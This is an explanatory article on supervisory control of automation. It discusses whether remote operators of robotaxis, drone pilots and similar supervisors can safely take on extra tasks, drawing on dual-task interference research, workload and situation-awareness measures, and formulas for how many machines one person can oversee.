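# Can people who supervise automated systems safely take on additional tasks?

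## What does a supervisor of automation do, and what counts as an additional task?

Supervisory control is work in which a person sets goals for an automated system, watches it and intervenes when needed. Power-station operators, air-defence crews and the remote staff who help driverless cars all do this work, as do airline pilots for much of a flight. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe it as a loop in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. The person gives commands to a computer, the computer acts on the process through its own sensors and controls, and a display shows the results. Long stretches can pass in which the person touches nothing, so an employer may reasonably wonder whether they could also look after a second machine, answer the phone or write up the log. It is hard to know how much of this extra work a supervisor can take on before the supervision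 suffers.

Automation changes the nature of the work as well as the amount. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes this change in US Army air defence, where gun crews once fired at whatever threatened them and Patriot missile crews now oversee software that can run an engagement by itself. The main problems it identifies in the new role are that operators lose track of the situation and their skills decay. It also reproduces a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the operator approves. At level six, it goes ahead unless the operator objects within a set time. An operator distracted by a second task would therefore delay the action at level five, but may let a wrong one through at level six.

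### One request from start to finish

A remote operator is any person who monitors, assists or drives a machine from another place. Most robotaxi companies use remote operators for remote assistance, which means giving advice or approval to a vehicle that continues to drive itself. *Human‑centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance* (Schrank, Walocha and colleagues, 2024) describes a prototype workstation for this job and includes simulated requests for assistance.

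A driverless shuttle stops at a puddle because its software registers the reflections of buildings as an obstacle, and it sends the operator a request. The operator's central screen shows a notice with the vehicle's number, its position and the problem. Clicking "Accept" moves the request to a list of current tasks and brings up live video, a map, the vehicle's technical state and a proposed action, which in this case is to give clearance. The operator studies the video, sees that the obstacle is only a reflection and gives clearance on a touchscreen. The shuttle drives on, and the operator returns to the overview of the fleet and any open requests. Other requests need more input. If a parked vehicle blocks the lane, for example, the operator plots a path around it point by point.

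Commercial services vary the sequence. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that meets oddly placed cones at a construction site and may send an agent a question about which lane they are meant to close. The agent can look through the car's outside cameras, see a three-dimensional picture of what its software has detected, and rewind the video. Meanwhile the software keeps working on the problem, and in most cases it solves it without help. An agent may therefore start studying a scene and find that the car no longer needs the answer. This takes up attention but barely shows in a count of completed work.

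Errors are most likely when the person interprets the scene. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. The car sent an agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. There was no crash, and five other cars passed the same bus. The board had not determined a cause when it published the account.

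### How much spare time each remote role leaves

Remote driving, which means directly steering, braking and accelerating a vehicle from elsewhere, leaves no room for additional tasks while it lasts. Bogdoll, Orf and colleagues (2021) explain in *Taxonomy and Survey on Remote Human Input Systems for Driving Automation Systems* how J3016, the standard terminology for driving automation, distinguishes it from remote assistance. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time, while a remote assistant supplies information when an event requires it and the vehicle does all the driving.

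Agents who assist vehicles only on request do have time between requests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that its agents do not continuously monitor a vehicle or set of vehicles. Seven companies, including the driverless-truck developer Aurora (2026), gave more detail in letters to US Senator Edward J. Markey. According to Waymo's letter, an exchange typically lasts seconds, after which the agent returns to a pool and waits for a request from any car. Between requests the agent has no car to attend to, but cannot control when the next request comes, so it can arrive in the middle of another task. German law removes some of the urgency. Schrank and colleagues explain that the vehicle must first bring itself safely to a halt, and the help it then needs must not be time-critical.

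Continuous monitoring is different because the supervisor has to notice trouble unprompted, so most of the time that looks free is taken up by watching. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested people who watched a simulated drone fly by itself for about ten seconds. Up to three other drones then closed in at 15 metres per second from roughly 50 metres away, leaving a little over three seconds to react. Participants had nothing to do with their hands until then, but they still had to keep watching. Patriot missile crews faced a similar problem. According to Cummings and colleagues, crews using the system's automatic mode had about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision to fire, which was too little time to sort out false targets.

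Real jobs mix these roles. Zoox wrote to the senator that its staff monitor the fleet but give guidance only on request. Tesla's operators watch a queue of help requests, but as a last resort they may take direct control of a car at up to 10 miles per hour. An additional duty that fits easily between requests becomes a hazard when they do. The line between advice and driving is also disputed. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that Waymo has remote human drivers "in a very real sense", even if they are not full teleoperators. The Austin case gives this argument some support. Bogdoll and colleagues point out that under J3016 classifying objects is part of the driving task, which the vehicle's own system must perform, and the Austin prompt asked a person to do very nearly that.

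The amount of spare time remote assistants have is not public. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey reports in *Remote Back Seat Operators* that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Utilisation, the share of working time a supervisor is busy, depends on both the number of requests and the time each one takes. Waymo's figure of about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 vehicles includes neither. The companies must have better numbers. Zoox, for example, tracks the utilisation of its staff in real time and takes robotaxis out of service or brings in more people when necessary.

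### What counts as an additional task

An additional task is any work added to a supervisor's existing load. The most obvious example is another machine of the same kind. The supervisor uses the same screens and procedures for it, but two machines can need help at once, and one then has to wait.

Other duties, such as talking to passengers, logging events and dispatching vehicles, belong to the job but differ in form from the main work. Schrank and colleagues note that German law requires the person responsible for an automated vehicle to contact its passengers after it has brought itself to an emergency stop. Tesla's operators take audio calls from riders. At Waymo, a senior group called the Event Response Team responds to collisions, deals with police and riders, collects data for official reports and arranges towing.

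These duties tend to arrive together when something goes wrong. The NTSB recorded that after a Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, California, the remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. An employer who looks at the average hour will see occasional passenger calls and vehicle requests that arrive separately, but a collision produces both within minutes.

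The remaining class is activity unrelated to the job. Schrank and colleagues give the example of Bad Aibling in Bavaria, where a train controller played a game on his phone when he should have been managing traffic. Two trains collided on a single-track line and twelve people died. Several robotaxi companies try to prevent such distractions. Waymo bans personal devices from its operations floor. May Mobility keeps phones out of reach and blocks general web browsing, and Aurora limits irrelevant conversation as well. A proper break does not count as unrelated activity, because someone else covers the work. Aurora tells its staff to leave the workstation entirely, and a Waymo agent who logs out receives no requests.

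Schrank and colleagues define secondary tasks a little differently, including a second vehicle's request, the operator's other responsibilities, and the search for extra information about the current request. For staffing decisions, it helps to consider additional machines separately from other duties, because planners can count identical machines and estimate the time each needs, but they can't rely on an average for the time a distressed passenger needs.

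### Workload and situation awareness

Workload is the demand that tasks place on a person relative to their available capacity, so the same request can be light work for a rested expert and heavy work for a novice who is on the phone. Cummings and colleagues draw performance against workload as an arch, with people doing worst when they have very little or far too much to do. They add that it is hard to predict the point at which more work makes performance start to fall, because it depends on the task, the pace, the level of automation, training and experience.

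Researchers most often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. The questionnaire is cheap and captures strain that an observer would miss. But a rating given at the end of a long session can hide a couple of important minutes of very high workload in the middle.

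Situation awareness means perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and predicting what comes next. In the puddle example, the operator has to see the water and the shapes in it, understand that the shapes are reflections, and predict that the road ahead will be clear. Remote work makes all three levels harder because everything the operator knows about the street comes through cameras, a network and a screen.

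The most direct way to measure situation awareness is to question the operator. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), the experimenter freezes the simulation, asks what is happening and what will happen next, and marks the answers right or wrong. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, found the most extensive evidence of validity for this method, along with concerns about its usability. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (2025) notes that such questions require a pause in the operator's task, so they suit a simulator far better than a live control room. People who expect to be questioned may also watch the screen differently.

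The usual alternative is a self-rating after the task, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART). People rate the demand on their attention, the supply of attention they had to give, and their understanding of the situation. The score is then

understanding − (demand − supply).

This arithmetic can make the results of studies of additional tasks misleading. If a second duty raises rated demand by two points and leaves supply and understanding unchanged, the score falls by two, and a reader may conclude that the operator understood less. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of ratings by control-room operators in which demand and supply grouped with the workload scales of the NASA-TLX, but understanding did not. They also cite a direct comparison in which SAGAT scores reflected how accurate people's knowledge was, while SART scores were closer to how confident they were, so an operator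 who is sure of a wrong answer can rate their own awareness highly.

Response times avoid self-report, but researchers have to time the right step. Schrank and colleagues separately recorded how long people took to accept a request and how long they then took to resolve it. Accepting a request takes one click and almost no understanding of the scene. In their experiment, a harder second task made people slower to resolve requests but not to accept them, so a manager who logged only acceptance times would have missed the effect.

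Researchers can also use a second task to measure how much spare capacity the main job leaves. In the n-back task, which the same team used, people hear a digit every five seconds and say whether it matches the digit one or two places earlier. If they put the main job first, more mistakes with the digits indicate less spare capacity. Researchers can also use the n-back task to add workload, in place of a passenger call or a second vehicle. Unlike those tasks, it has a steady pace and never involves dealing with an upset passenger.

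### What "safely" has to mean

If an operator answers 99 requests in ten seconds each and one in five minutes, the average is just under 13 seconds, which looks good despite the long delay. A claim that someone can safely take on another task has to account for such delays, events the person never noticed and decisions they got wrong, as well as average speed and how hard the work felt.

Missed events matter most where the supervisor must spot trouble without a prompt, and they are easy to overlook because an event nobody noticed produces no response time. Wrong decisions matter in every role. In Austin the damage came from the content of the answer, so timing the response would not have revealed the error. Companies recognise this to some degree. Waymo, for example, judges its agents on correctness as well as handling time. Measuring situation awareness cannot replace counting errors directly,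 because *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and performance.

The companies defend slow answers mainly by arguing that a car waiting for advice is already safe. Aurora says that if no specialist responds, its truck will carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. This limits the danger to the vehicle itself, but it protects other road users less if the vehicle stops in an awkward place. Schrank and colleagues cite a newspaper report that Cruise robotaxis blocked an ambulance and delayed a patient's journey to hospital.

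## Why does a second task interfere with the first, and what does practice change?

In the experiment by Schrank and colleagues, a harder second task slowed only the part of the work that needed a decision. Psychologists have three main explanations for this interference, each with different advice for employers. If people can make only one decision at a time, the two tasks should not need decisions at the same moment. If all tasks draw on one supply of effort, the second task should be easy. If seeing and hearing have separate capacities, the second task should use a different sense from the first.

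### Three accounts of interference

According to the bottleneck account, some step of mental work can serve only one task at a time. *Workload Demands of Remotely Piloted Vehicle Supervision and Control* (Wickens and Dixon, 2002) describes several versions. In the strictest, people finish one task before they start the next. In milder versions, they can switch between unfinished tasks, or the limit applies only to a single step, such as sharp central vision or the choice of a response. A limit on choosing responses is more surprising than one on vision. Nobody can read two screens that are far apart at the same time, but a limit on choosing would apply even when one signal is seen and the other is heard.

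Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people instead have a limited pool of effort, which they can divide between tasks in any proportion. Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003), in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, give the example of a pilot who needs 20 seconds to adjust the throttle and 10 seconds to bank the aircraft. Under a strict bottleneck, the pilot must do one after the other, which takes 30 seconds. If the limit is on effort, the pilot may need only about 20 seconds, because adjusting the throttle takes so little effort that the pilot can bank at the same time. Two hard tasks would together require more effort than the pilot has, so performance on one or both would suffer. Kahneman also allowed that the amount of effort available can increase when people have a reason to try harder, so the limit is not quite fixed.

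Driving is easier while listening to the news than while reading it, which a single pool of mental capacity cannot easily explain. Wickens's theory of multiple resources therefore divides this capacity along four lines. Perceiving and thinking use different resources from carrying out a response. There are also separate resources for seeing and hearing, for central and peripheral vision, and for spatial work (such as judging a path) and verbal work (such as following a sentence). The more of these resources two tasks share, the more they interfere. Wickens reviewed 18 studies and found that people did better in 13 of them when the tasks used different senses. But a voice or an alarm can pull attention away from what people are watching. In an experiment that Wickens and colleagues cite, people were worse both at watching traffic and at handling air-traffic instructions when they heard the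 instructions instead of reading them.

The accounts make different predictions about an operator who is studying video of a blocked lane when a passenger calls. If choosing a response is the bottleneck, the operator will be delayed whenever the call and the lane both require a decision, however easy the decisions are. If effort is the limit, a routine call will interfere little and an angry one a great deal. If the senses have separate resources, the call should interfere less than video from a second vehicle, which requires vision and the same kind of spatial judgement as the first video. Wickens and Dixon do not treat these accounts as mutually exclusive. A person may do two easy tasks at once but switch to doing one at a time when either gets hard.

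### The delay in milliseconds

The main evidence for a bottleneck in choosing a response comes from a laboratory task. People hear a tone and say "one", "two" or "three" according to its pitch. Shortly afterwards they see a circle and press one of three keys according to its position. They must answer the tone first. The shorter the gap between the signals, the longer people take to answer the second one, and psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. *Parallel and serial task processing in the PRP paradigm* traces the usual explanation to Harold Pashler, who separately varied the difficulty of perceiving, choosing and responding and concluded that the limit most likely lies in choosing.

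Suppose that people need 100 milliseconds to hear the tone, 250 to choose the word and 100 to say it, or 450 in all. For the circle, they need 80 milliseconds to see it, 100 to choose the key and 100 to press it, or 280 in all. These stage lengths are invented, but the totals are close to those of practised people in *Virtually Perfect Time Sharing in Dual-Task Performance* (Schumacher, Seymour and colleagues, 2001). Under a bottleneck, the key press is delayed because people cannot start choosing the key until they have chosen the word, 350 milliseconds after the tone.

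| Gap between tone and circle | Seeing the circle ends | Choosing the key starts | Key press | Response time to the circle | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 130 ms | 350 ms | 550 ms | 500 ms | 220 ms |
| 150 ms | 230 ms | 350 ms | 550 ms | 400 ms | 120 ms |
| 250 ms | 330 ms | 350 ms | 550 ms | 300 ms | 20 ms |
| 500 ms | 580 ms | 580 ms | 780 ms | 280 ms | none |

For any gap under 270 milliseconds, the response time to the circle is

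550 − gap.

Each millisecond cut from the gap therefore delays the second response by a millisecond, while the response to the tone takes as long as before. Researchers look for this one-for-one pattern when they test for a bottleneck. *Investigating differential practice effects on cued task-order coordination and coordination adjustment* describes a rival model in which people make both choices at the same time, but more slowly because the choices share a limited capacity. In that case, the response to the tone can slow down too.

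A delay of 220 milliseconds matters to a remote driver, whose car covers about three metres in that time at 50 kilometres per hour. It matters much less to a remote assistant who takes several seconds over each request. Much longer lapses are a greater risk for the assistant, and a brief queue for decisions cannot explain them.

### Switching tasks and picking one up again

Wickens and colleagues describe an experiment by Moray and Rotenberg in which people watched four simulated water systems. When a second system failed 75 seconds after the first, people took much longer to notice it than the first failure. They could have checked the other systems during that time, but they stayed with the first problem. Kerstholt and colleagues later gave people a way to stabilise one faulty system temporarily while they dealt with another. Most did not use it, although a few managed the faults almost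 ideally. Researchers call this tendency to stay with one problem cognitive lockup or cognitive tunnelling. It suggests that a supervisor with two tasks needs a reliable reason to look away from the first, as well as the time to do so.

Wickens and colleagues also use a model in which four things influence where supervisors look: how much a signal stands out, how far the eyes must travel, how often something happens in that place and how much it matters. A second task with frequent events can therefore draw glances away from a vehicle that rarely needs anything. In one experiment they cite, people responded more slowly and tracked less accurately when two displays were more than 6.4 degrees apart, about seven centimetres on a screen 60 centimetres away. The screens in most control rooms are much further apart.

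Changing tasks takes time even when the eyes barely move. *Transferability of Dual-Task Coordination Skills after Practice with Changing Component Tasks* describes a version of the bottleneck model in which the second decision can't begin until the first is made and a separate switching step is complete. Having to be ready for either task also slows responses. Early in their experiment, Schumacher and colleagues found that people took 51 milliseconds longer to answer a single tone when tones, circles and pairs came in random order than when they heard only tones. By the fifth session the difference was 2 milliseconds.

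Resuming an interrupted task is harder than switching between two finished ones. The operator has to remember what they were doing and what they meant to do next, and then check what has changed. Checking takes longer the more the scene has changed, so it takes longer for traffic around a stopped car than for a half-written log entry, which stays as the operator left it. Under multiple-resources theory, a verbal interruption would most disrupt something the operator was holding in working memory as words, such as an instruction from the police.

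### Pilots with one drone and with two

Wickens and colleagues tested the three accounts on work much closer to a remote operator's. Thirty-six student pilots, nearly all men and all with at least a private licence, each flew one simulated mission with a single drone and one with two. Each drone had its own screen, joystick and keypad. Each mission had ten legs, and on each leg the pilot flew to given coordinates, circled the building there, zoomed in and answered a question about it, such as how many tanks stood nearby. Along the way, the pilot searched the camera picture for a camouflaged bunker and watched four gauges for a bar drifting into a red zone, where it stayed for about 30 seconds.

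A third of the pilots steered by hand and read everything from the screen. Another third also steered by hand, but heard their instructions and an alarm for each gauge failure. The rest read from the screen and typed the coordinates into an autopilot, which steered for them and never failed. The table gives each result with one drone, then with two.

| | Steering by hand, no sound | Steering by hand, with sound | Autopilot, no sound |
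|---|---|---|---|
| Bunkers found | 57% → 40% | 45% → 28% | 92% → 79% |
| Gauge failures noticed | 85% → 73% | 92% → 98% | 93% → 83% |
| Time to notice a gauge failure | 7.2 s → 10.9 s | 3.6 s → 3.9 s | 8.3 s → 11.2 s |
| Time to report on a main target | 28.8 s → 29.1 s | 21.9 s → 26.9 s | 21.2 s → 25.6 s |
| Correct reports on main targets | 86% → 92% | 86% → 78% | 89% → 88% |

The second drone made no statistically reliable difference to steering or to the reports on main targets. The clearest decline was in the search for bunkers, where detection fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Without sound, pilots also took about three seconds longer to notice a failing gauge. Pilots steering by hand noticed 73% of failures, down from 85%, but that difference could be due to chance. Pilots seem to have prioritized what they saw as the mission and monitored less well. A supervisor who does the same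 with an additional task will still complete the visible work on time, so checking only that work would miss the decline in monitoring.

Sound helped a great deal with the gauges. Pilots who heard an alarm noticed failures in under four seconds, and flying a second drone made almost no difference. Sound did not help with bunkers, which pilots still had to find by eye. The autopilot helped them find bunkers by keeping the drone on a straight course, so that every bunker crossed the camera's view, and by freeing them from watching their path. Among the bunkers that came into view, pilots who steered two drones by hand without sound found 52%, compared with 79% for pilots with the autopilot.

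The autopilot also made it easier to resume after an interruption. After inspecting a bunker, a pilot who steered by hand had to find the coordinates again and turn back on course, while the autopilot resumed the route by itself. Pilots could call up forgotten instructions at any time. With one drone, they did this 2.9 times per leg with neither aid, 1.8 times when they heard the instructions and 1.5 times with the autopilot. Employers could give staff similar help by having the software keep each vehicle's task, its stage and the next step on the screen.

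No single account explained all the results. To test the bottleneck, Wickens and colleagues took moments when both workstations needed attention and compared the time pilots took to do both jobs with the sum of the times each job took alone. Without sound or the autopilot, pilots took longer than the sum, which Wickens and colleagues attribute to switching between the jobs. When one of the jobs was a gauge failure with an alarm, pilots took less than the sum, so they must have done some of the work at the same time, but there were too few of these cases for a statistical test.

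Pilots also took no longer over the second job when it followed the first more closely, although a strict bottleneck would have made the second job wait for the first. Wickens and colleagues found that pilots finished the first job sooner when the second followed quickly, and suggest that the pilots sped up under pressure. However, some of that pattern comes from counting only jobs that overlapped. A first job could overlap with a late second one only if it was already taking a long time.

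To test the shared-effort account, the researchers scored the difficulty of each part of the work and added up the scores for everything a pilot was doing at once. The totals correlated very closely with how often pilots called up instructions (0.96) and how many bunkers they found (0.93), but poorly with how many gauge failures they noticed (0.49) and how long they took to notice them (0.18). Each correlation rests on only six data points, so even the high ones are weak evidence. The fit for gauges was poor because the scores ignored whether a failure came with a sound. Multiple resources explain the gauge results best. The eyes were a bottleneck for finding bunkers because pilots had to look straight at them, especially since moving between the two workstations usually meant turning the head.

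Motivation may have affected the results too. In the earlier study by Wickens and Dixon, 18 pilots each flew one drone, and alarms did not help them notice gauge failures while they were inspecting a target, because they heard the alarm but did not turn to the gauge. This tunnelling did not appear in the later study, which offered prizes of $10 and $5 to the two best pilots in each group of six. Wickens and colleagues conclude that tunnelling is at least partly a choice, and that people can overcome it. But the studies also differed in other ways, and a mission of about an hour is much shorter than a working shift.

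Their answer to whether one pilot can control two drones is "only a very qualified 'yes'". They expected serious problems once the automation became imperfect. But the pilots had only 10 to 12 minutes of practice before their first mission, so more experience might have reduced the interference.

### What practice changes

Automaticity is the ability, gained by consistent practice, to do a task with little attention. Walter Schneider and Richard Shiffrin showed in 1977 that the kind of practice matters as well as the amount. People in their experiments searched briefly shown displays for characters they had memorised. Under consistent mapping, a character that was a target once was always a target. With enough practice people found targets quickly, and having to memorise more characters or search a fuller display barely slowed them. Under varied mapping, a target on one trial could be a character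 to ignore on the next, and search stayed slow and effortful even after long practice.

Remote assistance involves both kinds of mapping. The extended stop arm of a school bus means nearly the same thing every time. A row of cones may close a lane, mark its edge, or mean nothing because a work crew left it behind. Years of practice will help an operator spot cones faster, but what the cones mean will still depend on the scene.

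In *Skills of divided attention* (Spelke, Hirst and Neisser, 1976), two students, Diane and John, practiced silently reading short stories while writing down dictated words, for five one-hour sessions a week over about 17 weeks. Their reading slowed sharply at first and then recovered. In controlled tests in the seventh week, Diane read 331 words a minute with dictation and 329 without, and John read 477 with and 491 without. John answered 86% of comprehension questions correctly while writing and 96% while only reading. He showed no such gap in a stricter test some weeks later, recalling 90% of the ideas in a passage with dictation and 88% without.

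Diane and John had learned to write dictated words without noticing what the words had in common. Spelke and colleagues hid runs of 20 related words in the dictation, including a list that began "trolley, skates, truck, horse", but neither student noticed the category. They also missed whole sentences. When the researchers later showed them the lists, the students found it hard to believe they had written them. Three other people, who only took dictation, each heard one list, and those who heard the category and the sentences noticed at once. This is worrying for supervision because a person can appear to do both tasks well while missing a pattern that a less busy colleague would see. A remote operator could approve a series of requests correctly and fail to notice that they all came from the same flooded street.

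The students detected nearly all the categories after hearing three to five words once the researchers asked them to report related words, but they missed many sentences. Their reading slowed again at first and then recovered. After 16 weeks, they could write down each word's category instead of the word itself and still read at normal speed. Spelke and colleagues concluded that attention has no obvious general limits and depends on skills that people develop for particular situations.

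That is a broad conclusion to draw from two people, and it is hard to rule out that they switched very quickly between reading and writing. Spelke and colleagues reply that the switching would have had to take no measurable time. But the dictation ran at about ten words a minute, and the next word came only when both students had finished the last, so they had around six seconds per word. They could also pause their reading without missing anything, which someone supervising a moving vehicle cannot do.

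Schumacher and colleagues measured the remaining delay much more finely. Eight students responded to the tone and the circle when both came at once, with equal priority and a bonus for quick, correct answers. The researchers excluded one student who made too many errors. In the second session, answering both signals at once slowed the response to the tone by 121 milliseconds and the response to the circle by 46. By the end of the fifth session, each student had done 2,064 trials of each task. The delays were then 11 and 4 milliseconds, neither statistically distinguishable from zero.

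Even before that, doing both tasks at once saved time overall. In the second session, the slower of the two answers came after 725 milliseconds on average, while answering one signal after the other would have taken about 910. Jung, Janczyk and colleagues (2026) argue that multitasking should be judged by the total time both tasks need, because that captures the benefits of overlap as well as the costs. Total time is a sensible measure of output but a poor measure of safety if one answer is urgent, because the urgent answer can come later even as the total improves.

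Practice can reduce this interference. People may learn to choose responses faster or skip the choosing step altogether. *A mechanism underlying improved dual-task performance after practice* reviews another idea, that practice lets people load the rules for both tasks into memory more efficiently. The difference matters in a control room because, if practice only speeds up choosing, the delay will return whenever a decision takes longer than usual, as a remote operator's hardest decisions do.

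### Objections to "perfect" time-sharing

Two tasks may barely slow each other down even if a person can make only one choice at a time. Suppose a practised person needs 80 milliseconds to see the circle and 40 to choose the key, but 120 to register the pitch of the tone. The choice of key ends just as the choice of word begins, so neither has to wait, even though the bottleneck remains. *Serial Modules in Parallel* (Byrne and Anderson, 2001) describes a computer model based on a similar idea. Each of its parts, including the one for thinking, essentially does one thing at a time, but the parts run alongside each other.

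Schumacher and colleagues anticipated this objection and ran two further experiments. They first gave the same students the usual refractory-period test, in which the tone came first and had priority. The delay returned, and errors on the circle rose from 2.6% at the longest gap between the signals to 12% at the shortest. The researchers argue that a fixed bottleneck would have shown up in the first experiment too, so the students must have been holding back the second answer to follow the instructions. But the result could also be explained by a bottleneck that was hidden when both signals came together.

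Their other experiment provides stronger evidence for parallel choice. Eleven new students practised a version in which the position of the circle no longer matched the position of the finger, so that choosing a key took about as long as choosing a word. If people can make only one choice at a time, the two choices should then have interfered with each other. After six sessions, five students were still almost as fast doing both tasks as doing one. Two were moderately slower, and the remaining four were still about 170 milliseconds slower. Schumacher and colleagues attribute the differences partly to how cautiously or daringly students scheduled the tasks. An employer cannot assume that everyone who completes the same training will be able to do both tasks without slowing down.

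Later work has not settled the dispute. Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, reported on three experiments by Schubert, Liepelt and Strobach, in which people judged the size of a circle by hand and the pitch of a sound by voice for up to 12 days. They got faster and more accurate, but the researchers concluded that the two tasks still did not run fully in parallel. Even very small changes to the tasks made people slower and less accurate. Schubert's explanation is that the brain becomes good at arranging the steps so that they do not collide. By contrast, *What causes residual dual-task interference after practice?* (2006) reported four experiments in which some interference remained but there was no sign of a bottleneck, even when people had to answer sounds by hand and pictures by voice.

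There is also some evidence that people can do more demanding tasks in parallel. In *Simultaneous cognitive operations in working memory after dual-task practice*, six students kept two items in mind and updated one with numerical operations and the other with spatial ones. After 24 sessions, they took no longer to do the two operations together than to do the slower one alone. But according to a project summary from the German research funder DFG (2026), practice markedly reduces the loss of performance from doing two tasks at once, and nearly eliminates it only "in rare instances".

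### The conditions behind the best results

The people who nearly eliminated the delay worked under unusually favourable conditions, which matters much more for staffing than whether the remaining delay is zero or ten milliseconds. The rules were fixed, so a high tone had the same answer on the first day and the last. The tasks used separate senses and separate ways of responding. Schumacher's students used their eyes and one hand for the circle, and their ears and voice for the tone, while Diane and John read with their eyes and took dictation by ear and hand. All of them repeated the same pair of tasks hundreds or thousands of times. Changing one condition could bring the interference back, as Diane and John found when they had to read aloud while writing. How far a practised skill carries over to unfamiliar situations is a larger question.

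Some of a remote operator's duties could meet these conditions. Acknowledging a routine spoken message uses a different sense from watching a vehicle, has a fixed answer and comes up often enough to become nearly automatic. A request from a second vehicle meets few of the conditions. The operator has to use the same eyes, usually the same hands and the same kind of spatial judgement, and the right answer changes with the street. An operator who handled 100 requests a shift would reach 2,064 in about 21 shifts, but those requests would be a mixture of different problems, perhaps including only a handful in which a mistake could hurt someone.

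## How is the number of machines per supervisor calculated?

An operator who has to use their eyes and the same kind of judgement for every vehicle must deal with the vehicles mostly one at a time. The number they can handle then depends on how long each vehicle can run without help and how long the help takes. In the early 2000s, robotics researchers turned this idea into a formula for fan-out, the estimated number of machines that one person can operate at once. The formula is easy to use and to extend to additional tasks, but it gives a best-case estimate.

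### From two times to a number of machines

Neglect time (NT) is how long a supervisor can leave a machine alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to bring the machine back to acceptable performance. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, derive fan-out by counting how many interactions fit into one neglect time. Suppose that a robot can run alone for nine minutes and then needs three minutes of help. After helping it, the operator has time to help three other robots before the first needs attention again. That makes four robots in all:

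FO = NT/IT + 1 = (NT + IT)/IT.

The second form of the equation makes it easier to add other duties. Each robot repeats a cycle that lasts NT + IT, and the operator is busy with it for IT of that cycle. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this share the robot's attention demand. In the example it is 3 minutes out of 12, or a quarter, so four robots take up all the operator's time. With N machines,

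utilisation = N × IT/(NT + IT).

An operator with exactly as many machines as the formula allows is therefore busy 100% of the time.

Neglect time depends partly on choices by the employer and the robot's designer. Crandall and colleagues describe how a robot's performance declines while nobody attends to it. An employer who requires better performance therefore has to send the operator back sooner. Olsen and Goodrich note that a designer can also lengthen neglect time by slowing the robot down, because it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Lowering the standard or slowing the robot raises fan-out without making the supervisor more capable.

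### Twelve vehicles, or nine with another duty

Nickerson and Skiena (2005), in *Attention and Communication*, report that interventions in remote driving took 161 seconds on average. They took this figure from Scholtz, Antonishek and Young (2003), in *Evaluation of Operator Interventions in Autonomous Off-Road Driving*, so it comes from rough terrain and not from city streets. Suppose that each vehicle can run alone for 30 minutes, which is an invented figure. Then

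FO = 1,800/161 + 1 = 12.2,

or 12 whole vehicles. Each one takes up about 8.2% of the operator's time.

Now suppose that the operator must also answer passengers' calls, which take 12 minutes of every hour. This leaves 80% of the operator's time for vehicles, so capacity falls to

0.8 × (NT + IT)/IT = 0.8 × 12.2 = 9.7,

or nine whole vehicles. The calls cost three vehicles even if no vehicle ever has to wait.

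The calculation gives the same result whether the 12 minutes consist of twelve one-minute calls or one 12-minute call. But if the operator can't interrupt a call, a one-minute call delays help for a stopped vehicle by at most a minute, while a 12-minute call could delay it by nearly 12. The calculation therefore limits the average load but not the longest delay.

The answer also depends heavily on the two times. Nickerson and Skiena warned against generalising from one study and mentioned Scholtz and colleagues' observation that better interfaces might shorten interventions. More recently, *Trajectory Guidance* (2024) measured how long an operator took to get a car past a construction site, from the moment the car's own system disengaged until the car reached its goal. The average was 56.7 seconds when the operator drove the car directly and 72.6 seconds when the operator planned a path for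 it to follow. The table gives the number of whole vehicles for each of these interaction times, first without the calls and then with them.

| Interaction time | NT of 5 minutes | NT of 10 minutes | NT of 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 161 s (off-road) | 2 → 2 | 4 → 3 | 12 → 9 |
| 72.6 s (planned path) | 5 → 4 | 9 → 7 | 25 → 20 |
| 56.7 s (direct driving) | 6 → 5 | 11 → 9 | 32 → 26 |

Thirty minutes was probably far too long for the off-road vehicles. Scholtz (2004), in *The Effect of Situation Awareness Acquisition in Determining the Ratio of Operators*, used intervention times from arid and wooded terrain and concluded that one operator could feasibly control two robots in either. If those interventions also took 161 seconds, the formula would give a limit of two robots for any neglect time between about 2.7 and 5.4 minutes. Scholtz thought an operator could instead supervise one robot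 while doing a different task. But only certain tasks would be suitable, and the operator would still need some way of keeping track of the robot.

Operators spend part of each intervention working out what has happened. Scholtz, Antonishek and Young (2004), in *Operator interventions in autonomous off-road driving*, therefore examined separately how long operators took to gain situation awareness, and compared two trials in very different terrain. An average time from one place may not apply in another, even with the same vehicle and screens.

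### Counting only the machines that are working

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, began with neglect time but could not measure it well in advance. They put a simulated robot in a random place, gave it a random goal and timed it until it arrived or got stuck. People actually left robots alone for much less time than this, because they saw dead ends coming and redirected the robots early. They also distrusted the robots and gave them shorter goals than the robots could manage.

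Olsen and Wood replaced neglect time with activity time (AT), which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. Their formula is

FO = AT/IT, where AT = O × IT + NT.

O is the overlap, the share of interaction time during which the machine is also working. A car moves nearly all the time someone is steering it, so O is close to 1 and the formula becomes the usual NT/IT + 1. A factory robot does nothing while someone sets it up, so O is 0 and the formula becomes NT/IT.

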